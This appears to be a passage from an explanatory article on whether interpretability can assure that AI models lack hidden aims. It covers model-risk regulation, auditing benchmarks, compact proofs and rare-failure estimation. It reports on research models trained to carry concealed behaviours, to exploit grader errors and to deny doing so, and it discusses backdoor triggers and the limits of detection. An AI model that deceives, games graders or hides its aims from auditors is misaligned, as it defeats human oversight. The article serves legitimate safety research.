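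Bank regulators ask more of banks, though not on the borrower's behalf. SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk, told banks to examine whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. For vendor models, whose code the bank might be unable to see, it suggested relying more on testing how the output responds to changed inputs. In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. Barclays' British supervisor has had its own principles in force since May 2024. Under these, a model that is hard to explain may count as more complex and so require closer scrutiny.

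These rules mostly concern which inputs counted, what role the system played and what evidence shows that it works, and none requires anyone to trace a model's internal mechanism. Even so, a lender that lets a language model read whole applications may struggle to comply with Regulation B. It can't safely copy the model's stated reasons into the refusal letter, since Ahsan and Wallace found that such reasons can omit a factor that changed the answer. The lender could remove or alter one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes, but an address, a school or a turn of phrase may also reveal an applicant's race or age. A signal from the model's internals could help the lender notice such a hidden factor, and the lender could then test altered applications to check whether it affects the decision.

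## Ruling out failures that have not been seen

A lender can test for a hidden factor once somebody suspects it. A developer about to release a powerful model would like to claim that it has no dangerous aims or faults, including kinds nobody has thought of, which is harder to establish. Tests alone can't support that claim, because a model that misbehaves only in some unusual situation will pass every test that leaves that situation out. People cite this task most often when they argue that practitioners need to understand a model's mechanisms.

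Knowing a mechanism can help predict what a model will do in conditions nobody has tried, as the input "07" showed. Ruling out a fault requires knowing more, because someone who has learned that a model counts digits still doesn't know whether it also does something else.

### What silence from a probe is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden aim. The developer runs a probe for such aims, and the probe raises no alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the aim is there anyway:

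P(aim | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *p* is the chance before the check, *d* is the probe's detection rate (how often it raises an alarm when the aim is present), and *f* is its false-alarm rate, say 5%.

Detection rates can differ enormously between one aim and another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had an AI agent question models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs (94%), but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 (27%). The agent always had to submit guesses, so it was never silent as a probe can be, but its two rates serve to illustrate the formula:

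| Detection rate for the aim feared | Chance of the aim before the check | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 27% | 10% | 7.9% |
| 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |

A developer who measured a rate of 94% on one kind of aim and assumed it held for another kind, where the rate was 27%, would underestimate the remaining risk about elevenfold.

Running the check again may not help. If each run had an independent 27% chance of success, the chance that all ten runs would miss is about 4%. But a probe that can't detect a certain kind of aim will probably miss it every time.

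Practitioners cannot measure the detection rate, *d*, for an aim that nobody has imagined, because they have no examples to test on. This is the best reason to want a complete account of the model, which would make *d* unnecessary.

### Searching for aims that researchers have planted

The exercise that Amodei described took place at Anthropic, and Sam Marks and colleagues published it in March 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that graded it and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then looked for the hidden goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

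Neel Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a team with a sparse autoencoder won. One member, in New York, finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well.

It is unclear how much the internal tools contributed, because the team that failed lacked both the training data and the weights, and the lack of either could have caused its failure. With only four teams, one investigator's skill could also have determined the order in which they finished.

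AuditBench allows a better comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained some versions on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations, then trained all of them not to admit to it. The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end it named ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

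| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked from outside the model. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

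The result is partly due to the agent, which underused some tools, had trouble separating signal from noise, and sometimes failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might get more from the same tools. The test also left out natural language autoencoders, which did well in a similar test on one model. But the test was easier than a real audit, because the agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find, whereas somebody auditing a real model doesn't know whether to keep looking.

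### Proving a bound from the weights

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used knowledge of small models' mechanisms to prove that the models reach at least a certain accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer and no MLP, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. They worked out that a model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of it.

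There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the accuracy by trying them all. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that use the mechanism. Wherever a proof leaves part of the model unexplained, it has to assume that this part behaves in whatever way does the most damage. They designed 102 such strategies, of which these three show the trade-off:

| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
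|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the internals | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Intermediate | The model's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | Also the way attention grows with a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The intermediate proof is about four million times shorter than a brute-force proof. Because of the way attention combines the inputs, the researchers only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model gets the relevant ones right, it must get the others right too.

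More understanding made the proofs shorter, but their guarantees became weaker because the understanding was not exact. Short proofs of the same length could also give much stronger or weaker guarantees. One trick relied on knowing that certain parts of the calculation barely vary, and removing it lowered the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%. Some short proofs treated attention as depending only on the size of the number the model attends to, and their guarantees were tighter for models where this was closer to true.

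*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for judging mechanistic explanations obtained by any method. Even someone who doesn't need the guarantee can learn from its tightness how accurate and simple the explanation is.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that small errors add up. If a hundred unexplained parts each push the result up or down by 1 at random, they typically add up to about 10. Unless a proof accounts for why they mostly cancel, it has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. A large language model has far more places for errors to build up, and the researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

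Even a good bound on accuracy doesn't rule out a hidden fault. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A model that failed on exactly one secret input would still be more than 99.99999% accurate. To rule out such a failure, someone would have to define it precisely and then prove that it doesn't occur.

### The largest model that anyone at ARC understands

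In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest model that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but did not succeed.

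ARC counts a model as explained when someone can calculate its accuracy from the structure of its weights, without running it on examples. In the smallest case, a model with ten parameters has to pick the smaller of two numbers. The researchers predicted from its weights that it errs about once in 13,000 tries, and only when the two numbers are almost equal. Ordinary testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to find that rate.

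In the 432-parameter model, the researchers identified what five of the 16 neurons do. They used what they learned to build a better model by hand, with 99% accuracy against the trained model's 95.3%. But most of the other neurons had denser connections, and small errors in the researchers' account grew as they added more neurons to it. They could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy.

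Size may not be the only thing that makes these models hard to understand, because they have very few parameters to spare and each parameter may serve several functions at once. Still, showing that a language model contains no hidden aim by understanding all of it would require an enormous advance on this work.

### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

A developer might settle for knowing that a failure is extremely rare, but plain testing has limited power to show this. If a model passes *n* random tests without a failure, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would pass all *n* tests about 5% of the time, which is the value of (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ. After a million tests without a failure, the rate could therefore still be about three in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier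 and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested alternatives to plain sampling for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. They fed eight kinds of random text to transformers with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They ran about four billion inputs to find the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

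One approach searches for inputs that trigger the output, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects for this:

estimated probability = average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × (1 if *x* triggers the output, otherwise 0)

Here *p*(*x*) is an input's normal probability and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered sampling. If the search makes an input a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts for a thousandth as much.

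The other approach uses activations and needs no triggering input. It splits each final activation into two parts and joins every first part to every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about four billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the chosen token. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

Searching for inputs gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that searching must fail if a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password would present the same difficulty, so methods based on internals might be needed there.

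Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that input search often estimates a probability of zero for the rarest outputs, which is the most dangerous mistake in a safety check. Their method works on activations and divides one very rare event into a chain of likelier ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be divided into nine successive stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being passed. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

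ARC has also estimated the probability of rare events without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculate how each layer's weights transform those statistics. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples require, they could estimate probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error under 30%. With the same compute, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695.

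This is mechanistic in that the calculation follows what the weights do, but it doesn't give people an explanation. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. If it worked on language models, developers could get some of the assurance they hope to gain from understanding mechanisms, without having to understand any. So far the guarantees cover only networks with random weights. To cover trained networks, the calculation would have to account for the structure that training gives the weights, which is an open problem.

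Liu and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a prompt, using a method that already works on modern large models. The model writes many replies to the prompt in parallel. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished replies, for instance by their activations, then copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each reply has a weight, which the method adjusts so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, if two replies out of 100, each with a weight of 0.01, are replaced by ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.002. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies.

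The activations only guide where to spend computation. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the replies are grouped, so an uninformative signal wastes computation but doesn't bias the answer. This makes the method an unusually safe use of signal-level understanding. Training a separate model to recognise promising replies would be harder because there would be few examples to learn from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ turns up only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs.

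However, the method covers one prompt at a time, and another model has to score the finished replies for a specific harm. It can show that a known kind of failure is rare on a known prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic action over a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything a model might receive in use, but nobody has yet done this for a deceptive model.

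### Whether interpretability can rule out deception

Two models could behave identically in every test that is practical to run, even if one is honest and the other will misbehave when it encounters a trigger no tester knows about. Testers could tell them apart only by examining their internals. Orgad and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that establishing alignment requires interpretability. They argue that alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, and they doubt that auditors could find backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, through outside testing alone.

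Nanda used to find this kind of argument convincing. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a May 2025 post written in a personal capacity, Nanda calls it an isolated demand for rigour, because people notice that outside tests can't give certainty but assume that looking inside can. Internal tools also make errors, and models pack many concepts into the same activations, so an investigator who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it. It is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda compared a guarantee against deception to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

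The two positions are compatible. Orgad and colleagues claim that certainty requires examining a model's internals, and Nanda claims that even that won't provide it. If both are right, nobody will be able to certify that an advanced model is free of deception, and developers will have to decide how much risk to accept.

One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the other 0.1%. Another replied that explanations so far account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model they try to explain. Nanda was open to the first reader's idea under a stricter definition of understanding, but worried that harmful behaviour could still emerge from many pieces that each make sense, and doubted that anyone could reach that level of understanding.

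ARC's experience with 432 parameters supports Nanda's doubts for now. Nanda is less sure about the longer term, because large numbers of capable AI systems doing interpretability research might do what people can't. AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, so that possibility should be taken seriously. It is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify a developer calling a model safe today. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

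Nanda recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, reading a model's written reasoning, comparing the answers of many copies of the model, and setting traps that tempt it to misbehave. How much each safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in different cases from the others. Two checks that each miss 20% of hidden aims will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones.

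In AuditBench, two checks had different weaknesses. With chat alone, the agent identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and the animal-welfare behaviour in 60. When it could also read conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool, it identified deference in 41 runs and the animal-welfare behaviour in 37. Its overall success rate was slightly lower than with chat alone, so comparing averages would have hidden the benefit of using both. Petri works from outside the model. Nanda expects internal signals to miss different things from outside tests, which developers could check by recording which planted aims each method misses.
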